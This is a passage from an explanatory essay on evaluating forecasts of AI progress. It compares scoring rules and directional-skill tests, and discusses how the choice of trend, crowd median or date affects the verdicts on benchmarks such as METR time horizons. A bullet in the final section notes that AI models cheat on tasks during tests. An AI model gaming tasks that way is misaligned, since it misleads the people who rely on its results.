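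When forecasters are similar and there are few questions, it may be uncommon for one to beat another under every proper scoring rule. Ehm and colleagues also plotted scores for ten forecasters who each gave probabilities for 21 world events, using artificial data designed to resemble a real forecasting project. Only three of the 45 pairs had a winner under every proper scoring rule. For the other 42, choosing a different rule could reverse the ranking.

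Applying these plots to AI benchmarks takes an extra step because each benchmark has its own reference value. Biegert and colleagues had the same problem with temperature records, which differ by place and month. For one of their scores, they subtracted the relevant record from both the forecast and the outcome. An analyst could likewise subtract the trend projection for each benchmark. The curve at zero would then show skill at forecasting whether results land above or below the trend, and the rest of the curve would show skill at forecasting larger departures from it. But to average the curves over several benchmarks, the analyst would have to assume that a one-point difference in score means the same thing on each.

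### Splitting skill into correlation and bias

Murphy published another way of taking a score apart in 1988. It applies to single-number forecasts and uses squared error, with the average outcome as the baseline. The World Meteorological Organization adopted it in its *Standardized Verification System (SVS) for Long-Range Forecasts (LRF)*, which requires forecasting centers to report the overall skill score at each location together with its three parts. Leaving out a small-sample correction, the formula is

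skill = *r*² − (*r* − *s*<sub>f</sub>/*s*<sub>y</sub>)² − ((mean forecast − mean outcome)/*s*<sub>y</sub>)²

where *r* is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, and *s*<sub>f</sub> and *s*<sub>y</sub> are the standard deviations of the forecasts and the outcomes. The first term is the skill the forecasts would have if someone corrected their average and their spread. The second is a penalty for varying too much or too little, given how well the forecasts correlate with the outcomes. The third is a penalty for being too high or too low on average.

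Suppose four benchmarks rise by 10, 20, 30 and 40 points. One forecaster predicts half of each rise, and another predicts the right four numbers in reverse order.

| Forecast rises | Hit rate for "up" | *r*² | Spread penalty | Average penalty | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 10, 15, 20 | 100% | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | −0.5 |
| 40, 30, 20, 10 | 100% | 1 | 4 | 0 | −3 |

The parts of the first forecaster's skill score show that she knew exactly which benchmarks would rise most, and that doubling her numbers would make them perfect. That is far more useful to know than her overall skill, which is negative and suggests that her forecasts are useless. A gain ratio of 0.5 would also show that her numbers were half as large as they should have been.

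The second forecaster shows that Murphy's correlation term doesn't measure direction. Every call of "up" was right, yet the correlation is −1. The squared correlation is 1 because someone who knew to reverse the forecasts could recover the outcomes exactly. Correlation measures whether larger-than-average forecasts go with larger-than-average outcomes, not whether each outcome lies above its reference value. Murphy's split can identify a forecaster who is always too cautious, but it can't replace a direction score.

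The formula also supports Zhang's point that small forecasts can be the right ones. For a given positive correlation, the spread penalty disappears when *s*<sub>f</sub>/*s*<sub>y</sub> equals *r*, so a forecaster whose correlation is 0.3 should make forecasts that vary only 0.3 times as much as the outcomes. If her forecasts vary as much as the outcomes, she needs a correlation above 0.5 to beat the baseline, even with no average error. However, the baseline is hard to beat because it uses the average rise, which nobody knows in advance.

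Biegert and colleagues use a related split that works with many kinds of score. Once the outcomes are known, they adjust the forecasts to fit them as well as possible while keeping the forecasts in the same order. The improvement in score measures miscalibration, and the adjusted forecasts' advantage over the average outcome measures discrimination, the ability to tell high cases from low ones. The weather models differed mainly in miscalibration. The method needs a lot of data, because with only four benchmarks, anyone who happened to put them in the right order would appear to have perfect discrimination.

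### What is left of the dispute

If forecasters provide full distributions, much of the disagreement is about what to publish. An organizer can rank forecasters by CRPS and also report their Brier scores at the reference value and at a few higher thresholds. The Brier score at the reference value measures direction better than a hit rate does, because it takes account of confidence. The organizer can also compute a proper size score by deriving a distribution of absolute changes from each forecast and applying the CRPS to it on every question, whichever way the outcome went.

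Skill scores divide by a baseline's score. According to Gneiting and Raftery, this generally makes a proper rule improper, although for the Brier score the benefit of misreporting one's beliefs becomes negligible as the number of independent questions grows. AI tournaments often have few questions, so it is safer to award prizes on the original score and use skill scores for diagnosis.

The choice of weights remains in dispute, and theory doesn't settle it. The ordinary CRPS gives equal weight to equal distances on whatever scale the question uses. If a question measures time horizons in hours, the thresholds between 8 and 16 hours count eight times as much as those between 1 and 2 hours. If it measures them in doublings, the two ranges count the same. Both versions are proper. Adding a separate direction score is also a choice of weights, because it gives one threshold special importance,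 and it needs a justification just as equal weighting does.

The single-score approach also needs full distributions, which yes-or-no questions and surveys that publish only medians don't provide. Splitting a total score into parts adds no evidence. If a forecaster has answered 20 questions, her direction score is based on only 20 outcomes, which may all reflect the same surge in AI progress.

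## Statistical tests of directional skill

Suppose a forecaster predicted whether the best score on each of 40 benchmarks would end the year above or below its trend projection. Of the 40 scores, 24 ended above the trend and 16 below. She correctly predicted 18 of the 24 and 8 of the 16.

| | Outcome above trend | Outcome below trend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called "above" | 18 | 8 | 26 |
| Called "below" | 6 | 8 | 14 |
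| Total | 24 | 16 | 40 |

The forecaster was right 26 times out of 40, a hit rate of 65 percent. Someone who said "above" every time, without looking at any benchmarks, would have been right 60 percent of the time. Her record is therefore less impressive than it looks when compared with coin flipping, which would do that well only 4 percent of the time.

A low hit rate can be just as misleading. Suppose 36 of the 40 scores had ended above the trend, and another forecaster had said "below" 26 times, including all four times the score did end below it. Her hit rate would be only 45 percent, even though all 14 of her "above" calls were right. Henriksson and Merton point out in *On Market Timing and Investment Performance. II* (1981) that a hit rate above one half is neither necessary nor sufficient for forecasts to have value. They compare a forecaster who always predicts the same direction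 to a stopped clock.

### The Merton sum and the Peirce score

The first formal tests came from finance, where "market timing" means moving money between stocks and safe assets according to which will do better. Merton (1981), in *On Market Timing and Investment Performance. I*, studied forecasters who predict which will do better but not by how much. He worked out when an investor should pay attention to them. The answer depends on two probabilities: *p*₁, the chance that the forecaster calls a fall correctly when a fall is coming, and *p*₂, the chance that she calls a rise correctly when a rise is coming. Her calls have value if

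*p*₁ + *p*₂ > 1

In the example, the estimated sum is 8/16 + 18/24 = 1.25. A perfect forecaster has a sum of 2. The stopped clock has a sum of exactly 1 because it gets every rise right and every fall wrong. A coin flip forecaster also has an expected sum of 1.

The cut-off is 1 because a call is useful only if it changes the odds. Before hearing from the forecaster, someone who knew only the totals would give a benchmark a 60 percent chance of beating its trend. After she says "above", the chance is 18/26, or 69 percent, and after she says "below", it is 6/14, or 43 percent. If her sum were 1, she would say "above" at the same rate for benchmarks that beat their trend and those that did not, and the chance would stay at 60 percent whatever she said. A sum below 1 means she is systematically wrong, which is also useful to anyone who knows to reverse her calls.

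Meteorologists use the same quantity under another name. The Peirce score, also called the Kuipers score, is the share of "above" outcomes that the forecaster called correctly minus the share of "below" outcomes that she wrongly called "above":

Peirce score = 18/24 − 8/16 = 0.25

This score equals the Merton sum minus 1, so it is 1 for a perfect forecaster and 0 for one who always predicts the same direction. Granger and Pesaran (1999), in *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy*, worked out how it relates to the market-timing tests.

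The Peirce score doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Sitthiyot and Holasut (2023), in *A simple method for joint evaluation of skill in directional forecasts*, compare two perfect records of 400 forecasts. In one, the event happened 193 times, and in the other it happened once. Both records score 1, although the second includes only one correct forecast that the event would happen.

### An exact test

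A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, which here is that the forecaster has no directional skill (*p*₁ + *p*₂ = 1). It then gives the *p*-value, which is the probability that luck alone would produce a record at least as good as hers. By convention, researchers call a result significant if the *p*-value is below 5 percent.

Henriksson and Merton take the totals in the table as given. If the forecaster has no skill, her 14 "below" calls are like 14 questions drawn at random from the 40, of which 16 ended below the trend. The probability that exactly *x* of the 14 are right is

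P(*x*) = C(16, *x*) × C(24, 14 − *x*) / C(40, 14)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. On average, luck would give her 5.6 correct "below" calls, and she had 8. The probability of 8 or more is 10 percent, so her record isn't significant.

The calculation requires no assumptions about the size or distribution of the changes. But it is coarse in a small sample, because the number of correct calls must be a whole number. With the same totals and 9 correct "below" calls instead of 8, the *p*-value would fall from 10 percent to 2.5 percent, with no possible value in between. A skilled forecaster therefore has to meet a somewhat stricter standard than 5 percent.

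Diebold and Lopez (1995), in *Forecast Evaluation and Combination*, criticize the exact calculation for treating the totals as fixed, as if the forecaster had decided beforehand to say "below" exactly 14 times. They note that this problem goes away in large samples, where the test becomes equivalent to an ordinary chi-squared test of whether calls and outcomes are independent.

Henriksson and Merton also argue for a one-sided test, which checks only for sums above 1, because anyone who was wrong so consistently would notice and reverse her forecasts. That makes sense for someone who gets feedback every month, but someone who forecasts AI progress a year ahead might be wrong in the same way for several years before the pattern was clear. If an analyst considers that possible, a two-sided test is more appropriate, and it roughly doubles the *p*-value.

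### The Pesaran–Timmermann test

In 1992, the economists Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann published what became the standard test. It compares the hit rate with the rate expected if the same numbers of "above" and "below" calls were unrelated to the outcomes. Their 2006 paper, *Testing Dependence Among Serially Correlated Multi-Category Variables*, restates the test before extending it.

In the example, the share of outcomes above the trend is *y* = 0.60, and the share of "above" calls is *x* = 0.65. The expected hit rate without skill is

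*P*\* = *xy* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*) = 0.39 + 0.14 = 0.53

The forecaster's actual hit rate, *P*, was 0.65, so she beat this benchmark by 12 percentage points. The test statistic divides that gap by its standard error:

PT = (*P* − *P*\*) / √(*V* − *V*\*)

*V* = *P*\*(1 − *P*\*) / *n*

*V*\* = [(2*y* − 1)² *x*(1 − *x*) + (2*x* − 1)² *y*(1 − *y*)] / *n* + 4*xy*(1 − *x*)(1 − *y*) / *n*²

Here *V* is the variance of the hit rate and *V*\* is the variance of the expected hit rate, which is also an estimate. The standard error is 0.073, and the statistic is 0.12/0.073, or about 1.64. With many independent questions and no skill, the statistic would exceed 1.645 5 percent of the time, so the forecaster is at the edge of one-sided significance. In a case this close, the choice of software can change whether the result is significant. The formula in the Python library statsmodels omits the last term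 of *V*\* and gives 1.62.

The test is closely related to the Peirce score, because the 12-point gap equals 2*y*(1 − *y*) times that score, or 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.25. Pesaran and Timmermann also show that their statistic is approximately √*n* times the ordinary correlation between calls and outcomes, with "above" coded as 1 and "below" as 0. That correlation is 0.257 in the example.

So three reasonable-looking calculations give three *p*-values for the same 40 calls:

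| Test | Compares her with | One-sided *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | someone right half the time | 0.04 |
| Pesaran–Timmermann | unrelated calls, large-sample approximation | 0.05 |
| Henriksson–Merton | unrelated calls, exact calculation with fixed totals | 0.10 |

The coin-flip test is the wrong one here because most outcomes were above the trend, which makes her look more skilled than she may be. The other two tests differ mainly in how they handle a small sample. Analysts should choose between them before seeing the results, since otherwise they could report whichever answer they liked. Her record is weak evidence of skill on either test.

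The Pesaran–Timmermann statistic is undefined if every outcome or every call goes the same way, a serious limitation for scores that almost always rise.

Researchers can include some information about size by extending the test to more than two categories, such as "far below", "below", "above" and "far above" the trend. Pesaran and Timmermann give the categories the numerical values that make calls and outcomes correlate most strongly, then test whether that correlation is larger than luck would produce. But with four categories each for calls and outcomes, the table has 16 cells, and 40 forecasts would average 2.5 per cell. In Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations, some of the tests produced too many false positives when there were only 20 observations and three or four categories.

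### Counting the size of the moves

Merton assumed that a forecaster's chance of being right doesn't depend on how large the move is. Under that assumption, a call of "above" raises the probability of every outcome above the trend by the same factor, whether the outcome is one point above or thirty. Real forecasters may be better or worse at calling large moves than small ones.

Diebold and Lopez credit *Testing for market timing ability* (Cumby and Modest, 1987) with the point that a forecaster can do worse than the base rate and still make large profits if her correct calls come on large changes. To account for size, an analyst can compare the average change after "above" calls with the average after "below" calls. The null hypothesis is that the two averages are equal.

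Here are two versions of the 40-call example with invented sizes, in points relative to the trend. They differ only in how far above the trend the six scores she wrongly called "below" ended up.

| | Small surges missed | Large surges missed |
|---|---|---|
| Called "above", ended above (18) | +6 | +6 |
| Called "above", ended below (8) | −3 | −3 |
| Called "below", ended above (6) | +2 | +12 |
| Called "below", ended below (8) | −3 | −3 |
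| Average after an "above" call | +3.2 | +3.2 |
| Average after a "below" call | −0.9 | +3.4 |
| Pesaran–Timmermann statistic | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| Excess profitability statistic | 3.7 | −0.1 |

In the first version, scores ended about four points higher relative to trend after an "above" call than after a "below" call. In the second, the difference was almost zero because she missed the six largest surges. Her hit rate, Merton sum and Peirce score are the same in both versions.

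The last row uses a test that Anatolyev and Gerko (2005), in *A trading approach to testing for predictability*, proposed for financial returns. Let *s* be +1 for an "above" call and −1 for a "below" call, and let *d* be the outcome's distance from the trend, positive if it is above. The test starts from

average of (*s* × *d*) − (average *s*) × (average *d*)

The first term is what someone would earn per question by betting one dollar per point on every call. The second is what the same mix of calls would earn on average if someone assigned them to the questions at random. The difference is 2.4 − 0.3 × 1.8 = 1.86 points for the first version and 0.9 − 0.3 × 3.3 = −0.09 points for the second.

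Anatolyev, in *Nonparametric Retrospection and Monitoring of Predictability of Financial Returns*, gives the variance needed to turn this into a test statistic:

EP = √*n* × difference / √[(1 − *m*²) var(*d*) − 2*m* cov(*s*, *d*²)]

where *m* is the average of *s*. The second term under the root allows for the possibility that moves are larger after one kind of call than after the other. With no skill and a large sample, the statistic follows the same normal distribution as the Pesaran–Timmermann statistic, so 3.7 is strong evidence and −0.1 is none.

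The null hypothesis of Pesaran and Timmermann's test is that the sign of the change can't be predicted, while that of the excess profitability test is that the average change can't be predicted. In Anatolyev's simulations, where past returns helped predict the next return, the excess profitability test detected the predictability more often. But a few very large outcomes can dominate its result. For AI, it also requires a scale on which distances from the trend are comparable across benchmarks.

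A forecaster may be able to predict direction without predicting the average change. Hong and Chung (2003), in *Are the Directions of Stock Price Changes Predictable?*, explain how knowledge of volatility can make this possible. Suppose that scores end two points above the trend on average, but some benchmarks are much more volatile than others. If outcomes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, the chance of ending above the trend is 84 percent. If the standard deviation is 10 points, it is 58 percent. A forecaster who knows only which benchmarks are volatile can therefore give well-founded probabilities for direction, even though her knowledge is about size.

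The result of a directional test also depends on the reference value. Hong and Chung tested five daily US stock indices and found that past volatility helped predict whether a return would be above a high threshold, but not whether it would be above zero. Forecasts that show directional skill relative to a trend projection therefore may not show it relative to another line.

Another way to account for size is to count a directional forecast as correct only if the number was also close. Sitthiyot and Holasut did this with forecasts of Thailand's economic growth and inflation by three official bodies between 2001 and 2021. The forecasters had some skill at predicting direction alone, but they were at best slightly better than intelligent guesswork when a forecast also had to be within half a percentage point of the outcome.

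### How many calls it takes

A forecaster can have real skill and still fail a test because she has made too few calls. The chance that a test detects skill of a given strength is its power, and researchers usually aim for 80 percent. If scores are equally likely to end above or below the trend and the questions are independent, the number of calls needed is approximately

*n* = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(*h*(1 − *h*))) / (*h* − 0.5)]²

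where *h* is the forecaster's true hit rate. The 1.645 comes from the one-sided 5 percent standard and the 0.842 from the 80 percent power.

| True hit rate | Independent calls needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 617 |
| 60% | 153 |
| 65% | 67 |
| 70% | 37 |

A forecaster whose true hit rate is 60 percent has about a 32 percent chance of passing a coin-flip test on 40 calls. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster lacks moderate skill.

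Pesaran and Timmermann found similar results in simulations of tests that don't assume equal numbers of rises and falls. They generated forecasts and outcomes with a correlation of 0.2, which corresponds to a hit rate of about 56 percent when rises and falls are equally common. The tests detected the relationship about 10 percent of the time with 50 observations, 25 percent with 100 and 80 percent with 500. When the correlation was 0.8, which corresponds to a hit rate of about 80 percent, the tests detected it almost 70 percent of the time with 20 observations.

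Finance has long had this problem, even though it has far more data than AI forecasting. Beebower and Varikooty (1991), in *Measuring Market Timing Strategies*, simulated investors who switched between stocks and Treasury bills. Most of the common tests needed records longer than a human lifetime to detect timing skill worth about 2 percent a year.

### Questions that move together

All of these figures are valid only if each question provides new evidence. AI questions often don't, since one strong new model can raise the best score on many benchmarks in the same week. A forecaster who called "above" on all of them would get credit many times for one good judgment.

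If the correctness of any two calls has a correlation of ρ, then *n* calls give as much information about the true hit rate as this many independent ones:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

With 40 calls and a correlation of 0.2, the effective number of independent calls is 40/8.8, or about 4.5. This raises the standard error of the hit rate from 8 percentage points to 23. Asking more questions of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 5 at this correlation.

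The effective number of independent calls depends on the forecaster's mix of calls as well as on the benchmarks. Suppose the correlation of 0.2 is between the outcomes. If she says "above" all 40 times, a surge in AI progress makes all her calls more likely to be right, and the effective number is 4.5. If she makes 26 "above" calls and 14 "below" calls, as in the example, a surge makes the "above" calls more likely to be right and the "below" calls less likely. These effects partly cancel in her hit rate, so the effective number rises to about 26.

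Tests based on the Peirce score remove still more of the shared movement. They compare how often a forecaster says "above" when scores beat the trend with how often she says it when they don't, so a surge that raises every benchmark's chances equally doesn't make her look skilled. But this also means that 40 questions about a single year can only show whether she knows which benchmarks will do better than others. To show that she can foresee surges, she needs a record covering many separate periods.

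These tests still overstate significance when similar benchmarks move together and the forecaster treats them alike. Suppose the 40 questions fall into groups of about eight, such as coding, mathematics and science, and she usually makes the same call throughout a group. If outcomes within each group have a correlation of 0.2, her 40 calls are equivalent to about 17 independent ones, and the Pesaran–Timmermann statistic of 1.64 should be closer to 1.1, which is well short of significance.

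Recruiting more forecasters doesn't solve the problem either. A hundred people answering the same 40 questions still provide only 40 outcomes.

### Dependence over time

If progress is above the trend in one quarter, it may well be above the trend in the next. Because of this serial dependence, when a forecaster predicts the same quantity every quarter, a long run of correct calls may reflect a single lasting change.

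Pesaran and Timmermann simulated forecasters with no skill and varied how persistent the outcomes were. A test at the 5 percent level should give false positives in 5 percent of these cases. The uncorrected tests gave them in roughly 7 to 10 percent of cases when persistence was moderate, and commonly in 20 to 30 percent when it was strong. The error of the standard chi-squared test grew with the sample size.

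Their correction starts by writing the test as a regression:

outcome = α + β × call + error

where both outcome and call are 1 for "above" and 0 for "below". Without serial dependence, testing whether β is zero is nearly the same as the original test. To correct it, the analyst adds the previous period's call and outcome to the regression. The question then becomes whether the call helps predict the outcome once everyone knows what happened last time. The analyst can also keep the simple regression and calculate a larger standard error that allows for persistence, but in the simulations with strong persistence this still found skill in 10 to 15 percent of the smaller samples. Doing both brought the rate close to 5 percent, except with only 20 observations, where it was about 10 percent.

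The correction makes real skill harder to detect. When persistence was strong and forecasts were only weakly related to outcomes, the corrected tests detected the relationship about 15 percent of the time with 100 observations, 40 percent with 500 and 75 percent with 1,000. Blaskowitz and Herwartz (2014) also address persistence in *Testing the value of directional forecasts in the presence of serial correlation*. Another general remedy is to resample whole blocks of consecutive periods, so that the simulated records are as persistent as the real one.

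Overlapping forecasts create serial dependence even when progress itself has none. If someone makes a one-year forecast every quarter, a single surge can affect four outcomes in a row. Diebold and Lopez describe a solution for tests of forecast errors that also works for calls. The analyst splits the record into four series, one for each quarter of the year, so that the forecasts within a series don't overlap. She then tests each series at 1.25 percent, a quarter of the usual 5 percent level, and concludes that there is skill if any of them passes. Forty quarterly calls, which take ten years to collect, become four series of ten. To beat a coin flip, the forecaster would have to get at least nine right in one of them, which is very hard to do.

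### Testing again and again

Forecasting sites can update a forecaster's record every time a question closes. If someone checks for significance after each update and stops at the first good result, a forecaster without skill is more likely to pass by luck. Anatolyev calculated thresholds that allow for this. When an analyst tests every point in a finished record, the one-sided 5 percent threshold rises from 1.645 to 1.96, and the test gives the statistic less weight early in the record, when it is based on few calls. The forecaster in the example, who ended on 1.64, would need a clearly higher score to pass.

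If the analyst keeps testing indefinitely as new results arrive, the critical value has to keep rising. For a record that starts with 40 historical calls, the ordinary statistic would have to exceed about 2.8 by the time the record reached 80.

Testing many forecasters creates the same difficulty. If 100 people with no skill enter a tournament, about five should pass a 5 percent test by chance. An organizer who wants to identify the skilled ones can divide the 5 percent threshold by the number of entrants, but each entrant would then need a *p*-value below 0.05 percent. A better approach is to pick promising forecasters using one set of questions and test them on a later set, though this takes another year or more.

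## What direction means when scores mostly rise

The state of the art on a benchmark almost never falls, because a new system that does worse than the record holder leaves the record unchanged. In February 2026, METR added two models to its time-horizon results. According to akimakimov in *AGI Progress Journal*, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 390 minutes, slightly below the 394 minutes of the earlier GPT-5.2, while Claude Opus 4.6 reached 870. A prediction of "up" would have been wrong for OpenAI's next model but right for the record, and someone could have made the prediction about the record without knowing anything about either model.

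The strongest objection to scoring direction separately in AI is that if nearly every outcome is a rise, anyone who always predicts "up" is right nearly every time. The main exceptions are corrections, which nobody would want to reward a forecaster for predicting. For example, the 870-minute estimate (14.5 hours) fell to about 12 hours after METR fixed a statistical mistake in March, as recorded in the update log on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

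The Pesaran–Timmermann test also breaks down in this case. If all the outcomes are rises, then *y*, the share of rises, is 1. A forecaster who says "up" on a share *x* of the questions is right on exactly that share, so her hit rate is *x*. The rate expected without skill is

*P*\* = *x* × 1 + (1 − *x*) × 0 = *x*

and the numerator, the gap between the two rates, is zero. The two variances under the root both become *x*(1 − *x*)/*n*, so the denominator is zero as well. The result is 0/0 whether she said "up" every time or only half the time.

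One exception among 40 records hardly helps in judging a forecaster's skill at predicting direction, because the judgment would depend on a single benchmark. Suppose 39 records rise and one stays flat, and the forecaster says "flat" for *k* of them, including the right one. If she had picked those *k* at random, the probability of including it would be *k*/40, which is 2.5 percent for one pick and 7.5 percent for three.

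Finance has a milder version of the problem. Cheung (2026), in *When Directional Accuracy Lies*, reexamined a model for forecasting share prices that had seemed to get the direction right about 80 percent of the time, based on only about 45 forecasts. On a much larger set of stocks, over periods of about six months, the model was right 62.6 percent of the time, while always predicting "up" was right 70.4 percent of the time. Cheung therefore reports excess accuracy, the model's hit rate minus that of the always-up rule, here about −8 percentage points. This works for stocks because they fall fairly often. For a record that rises every time, the always-up rule scores 100 percent, so no forecaster's excess accuracy can be above zero.

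### Why "up" becomes a safe call

Christoffersen and Diebold (2001), in *Financial Asset Returns, Market Timing, and Volatility Dynamics*, derived a formula for how safe it is. Suppose a change is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The change is positive whenever it is less than μ/σ standard deviations below its mean, so

chance of a rise = Φ(μ/σ)

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. If the expected gain is 20 points and the standard deviation is 10, the chance of a rise is Φ(2), or 97.7 percent. A forecaster can be almost sure of the direction and still expect to miss the size by several points.

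For a record, the change in the formula should be the best new result minus the old record. The remaining 2.3 percent is then the chance that no new system beats the old record, which then stays the same.

Predicting "up" is even safer over longer periods. Suppose the expected gain is 5 points a quarter with a standard deviation of 5, and the quarters are independent. The chance of a rise over one quarter is Φ(1), or 84 percent. Over a year, the expected gain is four times as large but the standard deviation only doubles, which gives the 97.7 percent above. Over two years, the chance is 99.8 percent. Asking about shorter periods can therefore make plain direction more informative, although the answer may then depend mostly on which week a company releases its model.

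Knowing which benchmarks are volatile helps a forecaster set her probabilities, as in Hong and Chung's argument. But she will predict "up" for every benchmark with a positive mean change μ, because the probability of a rise, Φ(μ/σ), is then above one half whatever the volatility σ. Her hit rate therefore won't reflect this knowledge.

In practice, using volatility to forecast direction may help only a little. In *Direction-of-Change Forecasts Based on Conditional Variance, Skewness and Kurtosis Dynamics*, Christoffersen, Diebold and colleagues (2006) used it to forecast the chance of a rise in 20 stock indices between 1994 and 2004. Their baseline was the share of past periods in which the index had risen. On a score based on the absolute gap between forecast and outcome, their models beat the baseline in just under half of cases, and never by much. They did worse on the ordinary Brier score,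 which squares the gap. The results were much better in calm periods, but the researchers identified those periods by the volatility that occurred, which nobody could have known in advance.

### Moving the reference value

Defenders of directional scoring can answer the objection by asking a harder question than "up or down?" If the reference value is *d* points above the last value, the chance that the outcome will be above it is

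Φ((μ − *d*)/σ)

With an expected gain of 20 and a standard deviation of 10, the chance falls from 97.7 percent when *d* is 0 to 69 percent when *d* is 15 and 50 percent when *d* is 20. Direction is hardest to predict when the reference value is close to what well-informed people expect. The trend, the crowd's median and an expected date can all serve as the reference, but they test different skills.

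### Above or below the trend

Asking forecasters whether scores will land above or below the trend baseline tests their ability to foresee progress speeding up or slowing down. However, the trend depends on where it starts.

In January, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written in March, she explains that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours and that she went higher because recent growth might have been faster. In *Old/New*, Poleg gives doubling times for two windows of METR's data. Extrapolating from five hours over 365 days gives very different reference values for the two doubling times.

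| Window | Doubling time | Trend value after a year | Cotra's 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 188 days | 19 hours | above trend |
| Since 2023 | 129 days | 36 hours | below trend |

Both windows are reasonable. If the outcome were 30 hours, her call would be right by the first window and wrong by the second, because 30 is above the first trend value of 19 hours but below the second of 36. Someone who wanted her to look good could choose the window after seeing the outcome. Her 60 percent interval, from 15 to 40 hours, contains both trend values, so it would be unfair to treat her median as a firm call that the outcome would be above or below trend.

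The word "slowdown" is ambiguous in the same way. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post from early 2026, compares the original doubling time of seven months with a recent one of 3.5 months, and forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. If the doubling time lengthened to five months, that forecast would be correct, but progress would still be faster than the original trend.

A long window gives a more precise estimate if the rate of progress has been constant, but it probably hasn't been. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one index and finds a break in April 2024, after which the index rose 1.95 times as fast. A researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) starts METR's trend in 2024, partly because the earlier measurements look unreliable. But a window that short contains few models,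 so one unusual release can change the estimated trend.

The trend can change even when the window is fixed, because the data can change. When Cotra published her forecast on January 14, METR's doubling time since 2023 was 165 days and the best model's time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes. Those figures give a trend value of 22 hours after a year, slightly below her forecast. On January 29, METR released a version of the test with more tasks. According to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, the doubling time since 2023 became 131 days and the same model's time horizon became 5 hours 20 minutes. This raised the trend value to 37 hours, far above her forecast.

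The person who writes the question should therefore publish the trend value itself, along with the window, curve type and data version, before anyone makes a forecast. A forecaster who gives a full distribution is less exposed to these choices, but a direction score still has to use one trend.

Whoever chooses the trend also has to decide how long to keep using it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* looks at this problem in company safety policies, some of which are triggered when AI progresses much faster than the trend.

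This 2026 paper proposes a common threshold, which a model meets if it makes AI progress at least five times as fast as the trend for at least three months. The trend has to come from a fixed period, such as 2018 to 2024 or 2024 alone, because a trend that keeps updating can hide an acceleration. Suppose progress gets 50 percent faster every year. After four years it is more than five times as fast as it was in the first year, but it never reaches the threshold if the trend is reset to the previous year's rate, because it is always 1.5 times as fast as the year before.

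A fixed trend can make direction too easy to forecast when progress speeds up. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate of how much faster scores on Anthropic's own capability index have been rising. Against a trend that ended before October 2025, "above" would be almost as safe a forecast for that index as "up". A tournament should update the trend for each new round of questions, using a rule the organizer publishes in advance.

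Measurement error limits how small a difference can be judged reliably. In a note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) puts the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction. The two trend values for Cotra's forecast, 19 and 36 hours, differ by slightly less than a factor of two. Both also exceed 16 hours, and METR warned in May that its test was unreliable above that level.

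Estimates of growth rates are more reliable than estimates of levels. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies the old and new values equally does not affect the growth rate. It is therefore better to score direction by whether the year's growth was faster than the trend, using one version of the test throughout, and to record no direction when the difference is within a margin fixed beforehand.

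### Above or below the crowd

Using the crowd's median as the reference value tests whether a forecaster knows something other forecasters don't or weighs the same evidence better. Unlike a trend line, the crowd's median can reflect news such as a forthcoming model.

The organizer has to freeze the median and collect the calls at the same stated time. Otherwise, a forecaster can wait for news and then bet against an outdated median, as anyone could have done when OpenAI announced o3 in the middle of the AI Digest survey. The choice of crowd also matters, since experts and superforecasters can have quite different medians. The trend window can also affect the median indirectly, because if the organizer shows forecasters a chart of past progress, the chart's starting point may influence their median.

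If the crowd is too cautious on every question, a forecaster can get the direction right by always answering "above the crowd", much as they could by always answering "up" when scores rise. Doing so shows at most one insight, that the crowd is too cautious.

A published forecast can replace the crowd, provided it predicts the same quantity. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that AI could complete in OpenAI's own work with the AI 2027 scenario, a well-known forecast of very rapid progress, and with extrapolations of METR's results. Between June and October, OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than either implied. But METR's tasks are tidier than real work, so part of the gap in the level of task length comes from the kind of task, not from an error about the pace of progress.

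### Sooner or later than a date

For a milestone, the reference value can be a date. Predicting whether the milestone will come before or after that date tests a forecaster's sense of timing, and no one has to decide how many points count as a large gain.

For a record that never falls, however, asking when it will reach a level is often equivalent to asking how high it will be on a given date. The record reaches 36 hours by the end of 2026 exactly when its value on that date is at least 36 hours. If the date comes from a trend, the choice of window matters just as much as before. Going from five hours to 40, a full working week, takes three doublings. Starting in January 2026, the 188-day doubling time gives July 2027 and the 129-day one gives January 2027. A model that reached 40 hours in April 2027 would be ahead of the slower trend but behind the faster one.

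Scoring milestone dates too early also biases the results toward "sooner". Suppose the reference date for ten milestones is 2030, and an analyst scores only the settled questions in 2028. Any milestone AI has already reached arrived before the reference date, while those that will arrive late are still open, so every forecast of "sooner" that gets scored counts as correct. The organizer should fix the reference date before taking forecasts and wait until it has passed before scoring any of the milestones.

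### Quantities that move both ways

Some AI quantities have no built-in tendency to rise, and for these a plain call of "up" or "down" can be informative:

- The rate at which models misbehave in tests, for example by cheating on a task, can fall when developers improve their training and rise when more capable models find new ways to cheat.
- The gap between open models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, and closed ones can widen when a leading company makes an advance and narrow when others copy it.
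- Public concern about AI can rise after an accident and fade when people turn to other worries.
- A company's next model can score lower than its last one on a particular test, as GPT-5.3-Codex did.

The expected change in these quantities is often small compared with the standard deviation, so the chance of a rise is closer to one half. An analyst should still check how often each one has risen, since if public concern has increased steadily, "up" would be a safe forecast for it too.

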